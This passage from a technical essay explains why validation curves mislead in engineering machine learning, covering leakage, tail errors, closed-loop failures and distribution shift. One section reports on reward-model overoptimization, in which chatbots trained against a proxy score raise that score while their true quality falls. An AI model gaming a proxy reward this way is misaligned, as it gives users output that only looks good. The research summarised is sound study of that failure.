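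One reason may be that competing models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The same effect protects neighbouring checkpoints of the braking network.

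These findings carry over only partly to small engineering datasets. Mania and colleagues calculate that, with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, researchers could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance and still have a 95% chance of measuring every accuracy to within one percentage point. With 400 braking stops and a standard error of 0.08 m, the measurement for even a single network chosen in advance has a 21% chance of being wrong by more than 0.1 m. The contests in which Roelofs and colleagues found large differences mostly had test sets that were very small or that the organisers had not split at random. One had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against the effects of reusing a test set, and they leave open whether regression contests behave the same way.

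Another explanation for the benchmarks' resilience is that test scores are harder to exploit when a problem has many classes. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites evidence for this. The explanation does not apply to regression, which has no classes. However, the tuning runs that Schneider and colleagues studied suggest that regression is, if anything, less vulnerable than two-class problems.

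Benchmark users also mainly want to know which model is better. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice, and suggests that researchers consider it fair if every competing model has the same advantage. But a car maker needs to know the actual error in metres, and a bias shared by all the candidates still affects that figure. In the ImageNet study, the best CIFAR-10 model stayed first on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%.

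An untouched test set removes the selection bias, and engineers can put a confidence interval around the error they measure on it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping this set in a "vault". But if engineers create it with the same random split as the validation set, it has the same leaks.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Many engineering datasets consist of long recordings that engineers cut into overlapping windows. Suppose they want to predict how many more flights an aircraft engine can make before it needs an overhaul. Each window contains the sensor readings from 30 consecutive flights, and the next window starts one flight later. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 flights, and their correct answers differ by one flight.

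If the engineers now assign 80% of the windows to training at random, almost every validation window has a near-copy in the training set. The chance that neither of its immediate neighbours is there is only $0.2^2$, or 4%. A program that understands nothing about engines could find the most similar training window and copy its answer. If the most similar window is always the nearest in time, the program's average error is

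$$\sum_{d=0}^{\infty}0.2^{2d}=\frac{1}{1-0.04}\approx 1.04\text{ flights}$$

because each term is the chance that the nearest training window is more than $d$ flights away. On an engine that was absent from training, the most similar window belongs to some other engine, which may have worn faster or more slowly. The copied answer could then be wrong by dozens of flights.

A large neural network can behave much like this program. Its training and validation curves would fall together and stay close, which normally suggests good generalisation. Early stopping would not help, because memorising the training windows also lowers the validation error, so the engineers would see no reason to stop.

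The held-out error can be too low even when records do not overlap. A helicopter weighs almost the same from one second to the next, so all records from the first minute of a flight have nearly the same correct answer. A battery's capacity barely changes from one charging cycle to the next. In both cases, a network can score well by recognising the flight or the battery.

The size of the effect depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the test drivers recorded the 10,000 stops with 20 cars, 500 stops in each. Differences in tyres shift all of a car's braking distances by an amount that varies between cars with a standard deviation of 2 m. Each car's pressure sensor has a slightly different zero point, so the network can distinguish the cars and learn their shifts. A random split puts stops from every car in both the training and validation sets, and the validation MAE is 2.1 m.

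For normally distributed errors, the MAE is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, so 2.1 m corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.63 m. The network has not learned the shift in a new car, so the shift adds its own variance. The standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2.63^2+2^2}=3.30$ m and the MAE 2.6 m. The random split therefore underestimates the MAE by half a metre, and collecting more stops in the same 20 cars would not expose the difference.

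### Splitting by place

Locations can leak information between training and validation data, as cars can. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton and colleagues, 2020) examines a regression model that predicts forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data. The study used inventories of 11.8 million trees. Under random cross-validation, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When training and validation locations were kept apart, it explained almost none.

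Nearby forests tend to have similar biomass, climate and soil. With a random split, most validation sites are close to training sites, and a flexible model can use the environmental data as a substitute for map coordinates. It can then predict a site's biomass from the values at nearby training sites without learning how climate or soil determines biomass. Spatial splitting prevents this by holding out whole regions or removing all training sites within a certain distance of each validation site.

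Wadoux and colleagues (2021) object to this method in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If a model is meant to complete a map of the sampled area, most points on the map will have training sites nearby, so a test that removes those sites is too hard. In their biomass experiment, ordinary cross-validation came closer to the true map error than spatial cross-validation. Both were inaccurate when the sampling sites were strongly clustered, but ordinary cross-validation was less so. They recommend choosing the validation sites by probability sampling, which gives every location on the map a known chance of selection. The average error at those sites, weighted if the chances are unequal, is then an unbiased estimate of the average error across the whole map, however similar neighbouring places are.

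The two studies are compatible if they answer different questions. Ploton and colleagues show that the model has learned little that would help it far from its training sites. Wadoux and colleagues show that performance far from those sites can be the wrong measure when the sites are spread across the whole mapped area. Similarly, if the estimator will only run in the 20 cars that supplied the training data, 2.1 m is a fair figure and 2.6 m is too pessimistic. Few car makers are in that position, because they sell cars that their test drivers have never driven.

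### Leakage through preprocessing

Engineers usually clean and transform their data before training. If they do this before splitting the data, information from the held-out set can enter the training set even when no two records resemble each other.

The held-out error can be much too low if engineers use the whole dataset to choose inputs before splitting it. Suppose they have fatigue tests of 50 specimens and 1,000 candidate measurements, all unrelated to fatigue life. They calculate each measurement's correlation with fatigue life across all 50 specimens and keep the measurement with the strongest. By chance alone, that correlation will typically be about 0.46 in absolute value, enough to explain a fifth of the variation. If they then split the specimens, the correlation will tend to appear in the validation set too, because they used those specimens to find it, but it would disappear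 in 50 new specimens.

Other steps can leak in less obvious ways:

- Engineers often smooth sensor readings by averaging each one with those before and after it. If the split falls in the middle of a recording, the last training readings then contain some of the first validation readings. In service the later readings do not exist yet, so the network will also receive rougher inputs than it did in the test.
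- Some programs fill a gap in one record with values from similar records. If they search the whole dataset, validation records can supply values for training records.
- Augmentation before the split can put a noisy copy of a validation stop into the training set.
- An input may contain the answer. A battery's age as a fraction of its total life is an excellent predictor of its remaining life, but nobody knows the total life until the battery has failed.

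Rescaling every input by the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset is also a leak, although usually a small one when there are thousands of records. To prevent such leaks, the engineers split the data first, work out every mean, filter setting and choice of inputs from the training set alone, and apply them unchanged to the held-out records. With cross-validation, they have to repeat these steps in every round. Splitting first does not solve the problem in the battery example, so they also have to check whether each input will be available at the moment of prediction.

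### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The problem is therefore widespread, but we can't tell from this what share of all papers it affects, because they looked for reviews that had found errors. The proportion of affected papers varied greatly between reviews. An earlier version of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), lists a software engineering review that found errors in 11 of 58 papers and a satellite imaging review that found them in all 17 papers.

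In that version, Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models were much better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, none of the complex models did much better than logistic regression. They note that readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone, so they propose a standard form on which researchers explain why each type of leakage does not affect their results.

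Likewise, an assessor cannot tell from a validation curve in a safety case whether the engineers split the data by window or by engine, and has to ask for the list of records in each set and the code that prepared them. As a simple extra test, the assessor can run the copying program from the engine example on the validation set. If it does nearly as well as the network, the validation set probably contains near-copies of training records.

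### Choosing the unit of splitting

Engineers should split the data according to what will be new each time the model makes a prediction in service. If the car will be new, all stops from any one car must be on the same side of the split. If only the drive will be new, it is enough to keep all stops from each drive together.

| In service the model will meet | Kept together in the split |
|---|---|
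| New drives in the 20 test cars | All stops from one drive |
| New cars of the same model | All stops from one car |
| New cars on new roads | All stops from one car and all stops on one road |
| Later flights of engines it already knows | Earlier flights for training, later ones for validation |
| New engines | All windows from one engine |

To measure the error for new cars on new roads, engineers need validation stops whose car and road are both absent from training, so they have to discard stops that combine a training car with a validation road, or the reverse. When they split an engine's history by time, they also have to discard the windows that straddle the boundary, which is 29 windows if each covers 30 flights. If the model will be used in several of these situations, they need a separate error figure for each. None of these splits covers a condition missing from all the records,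 such as ice. To learn how accurately a model predicts in unfamiliar conditions, engineers have to withhold whole conditions from training.

Splitting by car makes the validation error noisier, because stops from the same car tend to have similar errors. If $r$ is the correlation between the absolute errors of two stops in one car, $n$ stops in groups of $m$ are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

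independent stops. In the example with 20 cars, $r$ is about 0.12 for cars absent from training, so 1,000 validation stops from two cars are worth about 17 independent ones. The standard error of the MAE is then about 0.5 m, instead of 0.06 m for 1,000 independent stops. With so much noise, choosing among many networks on the basis of two cars would bring back the selection bias in a stronger form. The engineers can reduce the noise by holding out two cars at a time until each has had its turn, and averaging the ten results. This lowers the standard error to roughly 0.15 m, at the cost of training ten networks. To reduce it much further, they would need more cars, since extra stops in the same 20 cars add almost nothing.

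## What an average error leaves out: rare large errors and feedback

Suppose the engineers have removed every leak and the braking network's true MAE on new stops is 2.1 m. They still do not know how often it is wrong by more than 10 m. That depends on how the errors spread around their average, which a curve of averages does not show.

### Networks with the same average

Suppose the safety analysis allows errors of up to 10 m. Network A has normally distributed errors centred on zero, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.1 m and so a standard deviation of 2.63 m. The 10 m limit is 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the error exceeds it on about 1.4 stops in 10,000. Network B is wrong by 1.735 m on 98% of stops and by 20 m on the other 2%. Its MAE is also 2.1 m, but its error exceeds the limit over 100 times as often.

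The mean squared error tells A and B apart, but it does not solve the problem, as network C shows:

| Network | Errors | MAE | MSE | Exceedances in 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bell-shaped | 2.10 m | 6.9 m² | 1.4 |
| B | 1.735 m on 98% of stops, 20 m on 2% | 2.10 m | 11.0 m² | 200 |
| C | 1.7 m on 99% of stops, 20 m on 1% | 1.88 m | 6.9 m² | 100 |

C has a lower MAE than A and a marginally lower MSE, but about 70 times as many exceedances. An average error only loosely limits how often large errors occur. If a fraction $q$ of stops had errors above 10 m, those stops would add more than $10q$ metres to the MAE, so an MAE of 2.1 m shows only that $q$ is below 21%.

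Engineers can use the same validation errors to plot the exceedance rate or a high percentile of the error after each epoch. The percentile has to suit the failure rate they can tolerate. The 95th percentile is 5.2 m for A and 1.7 m for B, which makes B look safer, but the 99th percentile is 6.8 m for A and 20 m for B. With 1,000 validation stops, B would have about 20 exceedances, and the engineers would notice at once. A would usually have none, but so would a network with three times A's exceedance rate, so telling such low rates apart takes far more data.

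### Direction and subgroups

The MAE counts an estimate that is 10 m too long the same as one that is 10 m too short. But a car that underestimates its braking distance brakes too late, while one that overestimates it only brakes early. If all of B's 20 m errors were overestimates, B would have no dangerous exceedances.

A safety margin can therefore increase the average error. Adding 3 m to each of A's estimates lowers the rate of dangerous exceedances from 73 to 0.4 per million stops, but raises the MAE from 2.1 to 3.3 m. Engineers who chose the version with the lower validation MAE would reject the safer one.

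They can build the direction into the loss instead. With $u=y-\hat{y}$, which is positive when the estimate is too short, the quantile loss is

$$L_\tau(u)=\max\big(\tau u,\;(\tau-1)u\big)$$

With $\tau=0.95$, a metre of underestimation adds 19 times as much to the loss as a metre of overestimation. Lengthening an estimate by 1 cm adds 0.05 cm to the loss on stops where it was already long enough, and removes 0.95 cm where it was too short. These effects balance when the estimate is long enough on 95% of stops, so training moves the network's estimates towards that level. The method works less well for very rare errors. With $\tau=0.9999$, on average fewer than one of the 8,000 training stops would be longer than the estimate, so the data would give almost no information about how long the estimate should be.

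An average can also hide a group of stops on which the network does badly. Suppose 900 of the validation stops are dry, with an MAE of 1.8 m, and 100 are wet, with an MAE of 4.8 m. The overall MAE is 2.1 m. If a later checkpoint has an MAE of 1.6 m on dry stops and 6.0 m on wet ones, the overall MAE falls to 2.04 m. Early stopping would then keep the later checkpoint, even though it is worse on wet roads.

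Real driving data show the same effect. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) examined networks that predict from dashboard video whether a driver will accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The weakest network was right 78% of the time overall and the strongest 83%. On straight roads both were right about 90% of the time, but in turns the weakest was right only 32% of the time and the strongest 51%.

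### From a tolerable failure rate to an error limit

Aviation safety engineers decide how often a dangerous event may happen, and work back from there to what each component may contribute. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this method to a neural network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that a distracted crew gets a warning. The network is a classifier, but the steps are easy to follow:

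1. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, for which the guidance allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine, allots the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Because an average flight passes two such signs, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000.
3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.
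4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of missing it altogether is

$$P=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which gives 0.5 in 10,000. With voting, a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough.

The calculation depends on the images being independent, and Pai concedes that images from one video of one scene are not. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in 60% of images, while the network's miss rate on the other signs is 9.5%. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the limit. But the system misses two thirds of the faded signs, and its overall failure rate is about 67 in 10,000, more than 30 times the target.

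Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirement, and that engineers must verify the system on realistic, correlated images. This defence is reasonable, but it means the per-image miss rate cannot replace a test of complete approaches to many different signs. The method also covers only missed signs, and Pai notes that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai leaves regression to future work, but similar reasoning gives a limit for the braking network. Suppose the car brakes automatically for obstacles and adds 10 m to each estimate as a margin. The maker tolerates one collision from this cause in 10 million hours of driving. An emergency stop happens once in 1,000 hours, and half of the stops in which the network underestimates the distance by more than 10 m end in a collision. The tolerable rate $q$ of such underestimates then follows from

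$$10^{-7}=10^{-3}\times 0.5\times q$$

which gives $q=2\times10^{-4}$, or 2 in 10,000 emergency stops. Network A, with 0.7 in 10,000, meets this. If B's large errors are underestimates, B exceeds it a hundredfold.

For bell-shaped errors centred on zero, the same limit corresponds to an MAE of 2.25 m. B would pass a requirement of "MAE below 2.25 m", even though that requirement would appear to come from the hazard analysis. The requirement should therefore limit the exceedance rate itself. It should also apply to emergency stops, which are probably harder and from higher speeds than most of the stops the test drivers recorded.

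### How small errors compound

Once the car acts on the network's estimates, each estimate can affect the next input. If the network underestimates the distance, the car starts braking late and has to brake harder. Brake pressure is one of the network's inputs, so its next estimate may be for a kind of stop that the test drivers rarely made.

Engineers call a test on recorded data open-loop, and a test in which the model's outputs affect its later inputs closed-loop. A car that steers itself shows how much the results can differ. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the centre of the lane after $t$ steps, and suppose the network's steering error adds $\varepsilon=1$ cm at every step:

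$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\varepsilon,\qquad x_H=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-a^H}{1-a}$$

The number $a$ is the factor by which an existing displacement is multiplied at each step. If the network steers back and removes a tenth of the displacement at each step, $a$ is 0.9 and the car settles 10 cm from the centre. If the network does not correct it, $a$ is 1 and the car is 1 m off after 100 steps. If the network reacts wrongly to the unfamiliar view and makes the displacement 5% larger at each step, $a$ is 1.05 and the car is 26 m off after 100 steps. The open-loop error can be the same in all three cases, because a human driver was near the centre of the lane in every recorded image.

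Feedback can amplify errors even in stable systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for networks that learn to copy an expert's actions. In some systems where disturbances die away by themselves, the error of any smooth, deterministic network in operation grows exponentially with the number of steps, relative to the error achievable on the expert's own data. This happens because the expert's recordings fit two different systems, and corrections that would stabilise one would destabilise the other.

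This is a worst-case result with exceptions. Errors stay limited if the expert's recordings vary enough to cover the situations around the usual path. In simulations, networks that predicted several actions at a time and carried them out as a block also did much better.

### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results in a driving simulator. They trained 45 networks to predict the steering angle, varying the training method, the network depth and the amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. They measured each network's error on recorded drives, then tested its steering on 25 routes while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

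In a town and weather absent from training, the mean squared steering error had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with the share of routes completed, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Two networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its routes and the other crashed on every route. The one that crashed made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

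Two other error measures correlated with success more strongly than the MSE did. The correlation was 0.61 for the MAE and 0.64 for a count of how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the correct angle. This count identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 for the MSE. Changing the validation data helped even more. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side-facing cameras, the correlation for the MSE rose from 0.39 to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether the network can steer back.

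These improvements held only partly in a harder test. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 networks on longer routes and scored them for collisions and traffic offences as well as progress. The count that had reached 0.64 now reached 0.56. They got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain, measuring uncertainty by how much its predictions varied with dropout left on. They also optimised the weights in this measure, which may have inflated the result.

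Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for more recent driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths had no significant rank correlation with driving performance (−0.36). Among the systems trained without help from an expert model, the one with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. A safety-based score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight systems. This score drops to zero if the predicted path would cause a collision or leave the road, so good predictions elsewhere cannot make up for a crash. Eight systems is a small sample, and Aich and colleagues found a score of this type less reliable than their own measure.

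Open-loop error may be more useful for comparing similar networks. Wang and colleagues cite work by the self-driving car company Waymo in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not between families. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons besides compounding errors why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. For example, an open-loop test can penalise a safe manoeuvre because the human driver chose another, and the other road users in a recording do not react to the network's actions.

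### Robots that never start

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, repeated such comparisons with a robot arm that learned by imitating human demonstrations. He trained four types of network to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. He then compared the errors of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real arm.

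The networks with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of the trials the arm never moved. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault, because the person always moved the arm. The fault even lowered the held-out error slightly, since the correct answer in the first few frames was to keep still. When Cowling removed these frames from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although nothing in the validation error had predicted this.

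Part of the mismatch arises because Cowling measured the error over more future steps for some networks than for others. But he used the same number of steps for two of the network types. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Most of this difference came from trials in which the arm never moved. In the other trials, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

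For two of the four types of network, the validation loss was misleading even as a guide to when to stop training. These networks learn by removing artificial noise from demonstrated movements, and the loss measures how well they do that. During training, the validation loss rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the movements stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of the planned training. Cowling concludes that the error of the movements is suitable for deciding when to stop, but not for choosing between types of network. His results come from one task in one laboratory, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations.

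*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the error only at the moments that decide the outcome, such as the grasp. Across 27 networks in simulation, this strengthened the rank correlation with success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be ideal. The ordinary MSE perfectly ranked five networks that differed only in training time, but it ranked five that differed only in the amount of training data almost in reverse.

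*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives each predicted action a score of 1 if it is within the normal variation between successful demonstrations, and a lower score otherwise. It then multiplies the scores step by step and averages the running product. Suppose one step in a ten-step movement scores 0.2 and the rest score 1. If the low score is at the third step, the running product is 1 for two steps and 0.2 for the remaining eight, so the average is 0.36. If it is at the ninth, the average is 0.84. An earlier error lowers the average more because it reduces the running product at every later step.

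In simulations of eight tasks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with success across the 12 checkpoints of a training run, compared with 0.52 for the validation loss (1 is ideal). When Kim and colleagues used recordings of successful robots in place of human demonstrations, the correlation for their score was still 0.79, but the correlation for the validation loss fell to −0.10. Engineers therefore cannot count on a perfect ranking like the one in the study by Huang and colleagues, even within a single run.

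### Force errors and molecular simulation

Feedback also matters outside driving, such as when a neural network predicts forces in molecular dynamics. The simulation program calculates the forces on all atoms, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Neural networks can predict the forces much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can, and researchers usually judge the networks by their average force error on held-out arrangements of atoms.

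Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, tested nine such networks by running the simulations. For water, they ran each network five times for up to 500 picoseconds and recorded how long the simulated liquid stayed physically plausible. Four of the networks show how weakly this depended on the force error:

| Network | Mean force error (meV/Å) | Stable for (ps, of 500) |
|---|---|---|
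| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine models, but its simulations soon collapsed. Small errors moved the atoms into arrangements that were not in the training data, where the network predicted extreme forces. Neither more training data nor smaller time steps solved the problem. SphereNet had the highest force error, and its simulations stayed stable throughout but got the properties of water wrong, so stability does not guarantee an accurate simulation either.

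For a solid battery material, by contrast, most of the networks were stable, and those with lower force errors generally predicted lithium-ion movement better. Fu and colleagues note that this material changes more slowly than liquid water. A low average error can therefore be a good sign in one system and misleading in another, and engineers have to run the simulation to find out which.

### Scores that a system learns to maximise

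A model's errors do even more harm when another system searches for inputs that give a high output. This happens with reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model resembles a regression model because it gives each response a score, but nobody has measured the correct score. Developers train it on people's choices between two responses, and its validation loss measures how well it predicts such choices on held-out pairs. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

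Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a chatbot's responses are optimised too strongly for a reward model's score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models. They then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores and checked them against the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

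They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. The gold score followed a different formula in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the responses have moved from those of the original chatbot, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it has fallen back to its starting value.

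Part of the cause is the selection effect that makes the best of many checkpoints look better than it is. The highest-scoring response tends to be one that the reward model overrates. But Gao and colleagues show that if the overrating were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than expected. The fall in the gold score needs another explanation, such as more frequent large errors or responses unlike any in the training data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when very large errors are common enough, a chatbot can reach an arbitrarily high score without becoming more useful, even if training penalises it for moving away from the original model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have errors of this type.

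Later work found the same rise and fall with other kinds of score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a chatbot learned to satisfy written marking criteria for medical answers. Its score on the criteria used for the comparison rose to 72%, but its score on a separate, more trustworthy assessment peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same pattern in chatbots trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

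The validation loss of a reward model has some value as evidence. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), poor results on held-out comparisons roughly predicted poor results after training. Among reasonably good reward models, however, scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 with little effect on the finished chatbot. A mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot, or between the prompts used to train them, harmed the chatbot much more.

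Engineers meet the same problem when they use a regression model to search for a design. Suppose a network predicts the fatigue life of 1,000 versions of an aircraft part that would all last equally long. If its errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 10%, the longest prediction will be 32% too high on average. The prediction for the chosen part would be too high even if the network had an excellent validation curve, so the engineers need to test that part physically.

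## Why models with the same curve can differ in new conditions

A validation set estimates a network's error only for the distribution from which the engineers drew it. To see what this leaves out, they can write the expected error as an average over conditions. Let $p(c)$ be the share of recorded stops in condition $c$, $q(c)$ the share of stops in that condition in service, and $e(c)$ the network's MAE in it. Then

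$$R_{\text{dev}}=\sum_c p(c)\,e(c)\qquad R_{\text{service}}=\sum_c q(c)\,e(c)$$

The braking network's MAE of 2.1 m is the weighted average of 1.8 m on dry stops (90%) and 4.8 m on wet ones (10%). Suppose customers make 5% of their stops on ice, with an average error of 20 m, and their other stops resemble the recorded ones. The MAE in service is then $0.95\times2.1+0.05\times20$, or about 3.0 m. The test drivers never braked on ice, so $p(\text{ice})$ is zero and the error on ice does not affect any point of the validation curve.

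*Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) gives the same warning about power grids. It trains networks to predict how close a planned North Sea wind power hub is to instability. If the test data do not match the conditions of use, a network that does extremely well in the test can do very badly in operation, and its users will trust it too much.

In drug discovery, random splits often put nearly identical molecules in both the training and test sets. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that splits designed to make the test molecules very different from the training molecules overestimate the error in later use, and that splits by date give the closest estimate.

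### Kinds of shift

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) lists several faults of development data. The sample may be too sparse, cover only one region of the problem, or contain conditions in the wrong proportions. Wrong proportions are the easiest to deal with. For example, a car sold in a rainy country makes more wet stops than the test drivers did, but the engineers have data on wet stops and can calculate the effect.

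Known conditions can also occur in new combinations. Suppose the drivers braked from 10 and 20 m/s on dry roads, but only from 10 m/s on wet ones. With friction values of 0.75 and 0.45, the dry braking distances are 6.8 and 27.2 m and the wet one is 11.3 m. One network might learn that a wet road adds 4.5 m, and another that it multiplies the distance by 1.67. Both fit all the recorded stops perfectly. For a wet stop from 20 m/s, the first predicts 31.7 m and the second 45.4 m, which is correct. Checking each input separately would not reveal the problem, because both that speed and that rain reading appear in the recorded data.

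*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) describes the standard test for this problem, which is to train on some combinations of two attributes and test on all the others. Recording every combination is rarely possible. Stiasny and colleagues point out that ten inputs divided into ten steps each give 10 billion combinations. Even the braking network's four inputs would give 10,000, more than its 8,000 training stops.

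Values outside the sampled range are usually even harder to predict. The coefficient of friction on ice is about 0.15, far below anything the test drivers encountered, so the network's prediction depends on how its design happens to extend the pattern from other roads. Researchers in weather forecasting and engineering measure such errors by leaving all the data from some conditions out of training and then testing on it.

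### Importance weighting

When only the proportions change, engineers can correct the validation error without recording new stops. They multiply each stop's error by a weight, which is the frequency of such stops in service divided by their frequency in the validation data:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\qquad R_{\text{service}}=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x)\,|y-f(x)|\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,|y_i-\hat{y}_i|$$

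The weights turn an average over the recorded stops into an average over the stops in service, because $p(x)\,w(x)=q(x)$. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Shimodaira studied it for shifts of this kind in 2000, and Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to cross-validation in 2007.

Suppose 40% of stops in service are wet. Each dry validation stop gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and each wet one a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The earlier checkpoint's weighted MAE is 3.0 m. Ordinary early stopping would keep the later checkpoint, which has an MAE of 1.6 m on dry roads and 6.0 m on wet ones. Its weighted MAE is 3.36 m, so under this weighting the engineers should keep the earlier one.

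Weighting makes the estimate noisier because fewer stops determine most of the result. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Here the 1,000 validation stops give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been wet, the effective sample size would be about 61.

The method also assumes that the error in each condition is the same in service as in development. If "wet" meant drizzle for the test drivers and standing water for the customers, the corrected figure would still be too low.

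For ice, the weight would be 0.05 divided by zero, so the formula cannot be used. A single icy stop among the 1,000 would help very little, because it would have a weight of 50. The estimated MAE would be 3.0 m if the network were wrong by 20 m on that stop, and 2.2 m if it were wrong by 5 m.

### Predicting performance in a new domain

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, tested this reweighting on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Scenarios differ in the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. They ran 100,000 scenarios spread evenly over all possible values, and the robot collided with the obstacle in 5.47% of them. They then divided the scenarios into 1,000 cells and measured the rates of success and failure in each.

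Weighting each cell by how often it would occur in a new mix of scenarios predicts the results for that mix. In the original tests, every collision happened when the goal was more than 38 inches away, so reweighting predicts no collisions for goals within 30 inches. For goals spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches, it predicts a collision rate of 13.7%. Across four new mixes, the predicted rates of success, collision and other failures were all within 2 percentage points of the rates in new simulations. But the method needs at least one test in every cell, and three numbers rarely describe a real environment as completely as they describe these simulations.

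*Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a network that detects pedestrians in dashboard images. An algorithm chose the available scene descriptions that best explained the network's misses: image brightness, street type and whether the pedestrian was in the road. Together these gave 60 contexts. The researchers measured the miss rate in each context on 10,000 images and assumed that the network would miss every pedestrian in a context they had not tested.

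They then predicted the share of pedestrians that the network would detect in four new settings, such as large groups at night. The errors were 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and 2 to 5 for those in it. For pedestrians in the road, every prediction was too low, which is safer than too high. The researchers attributed this to the untested contexts, since the test images contained only 484 such pedestrians.

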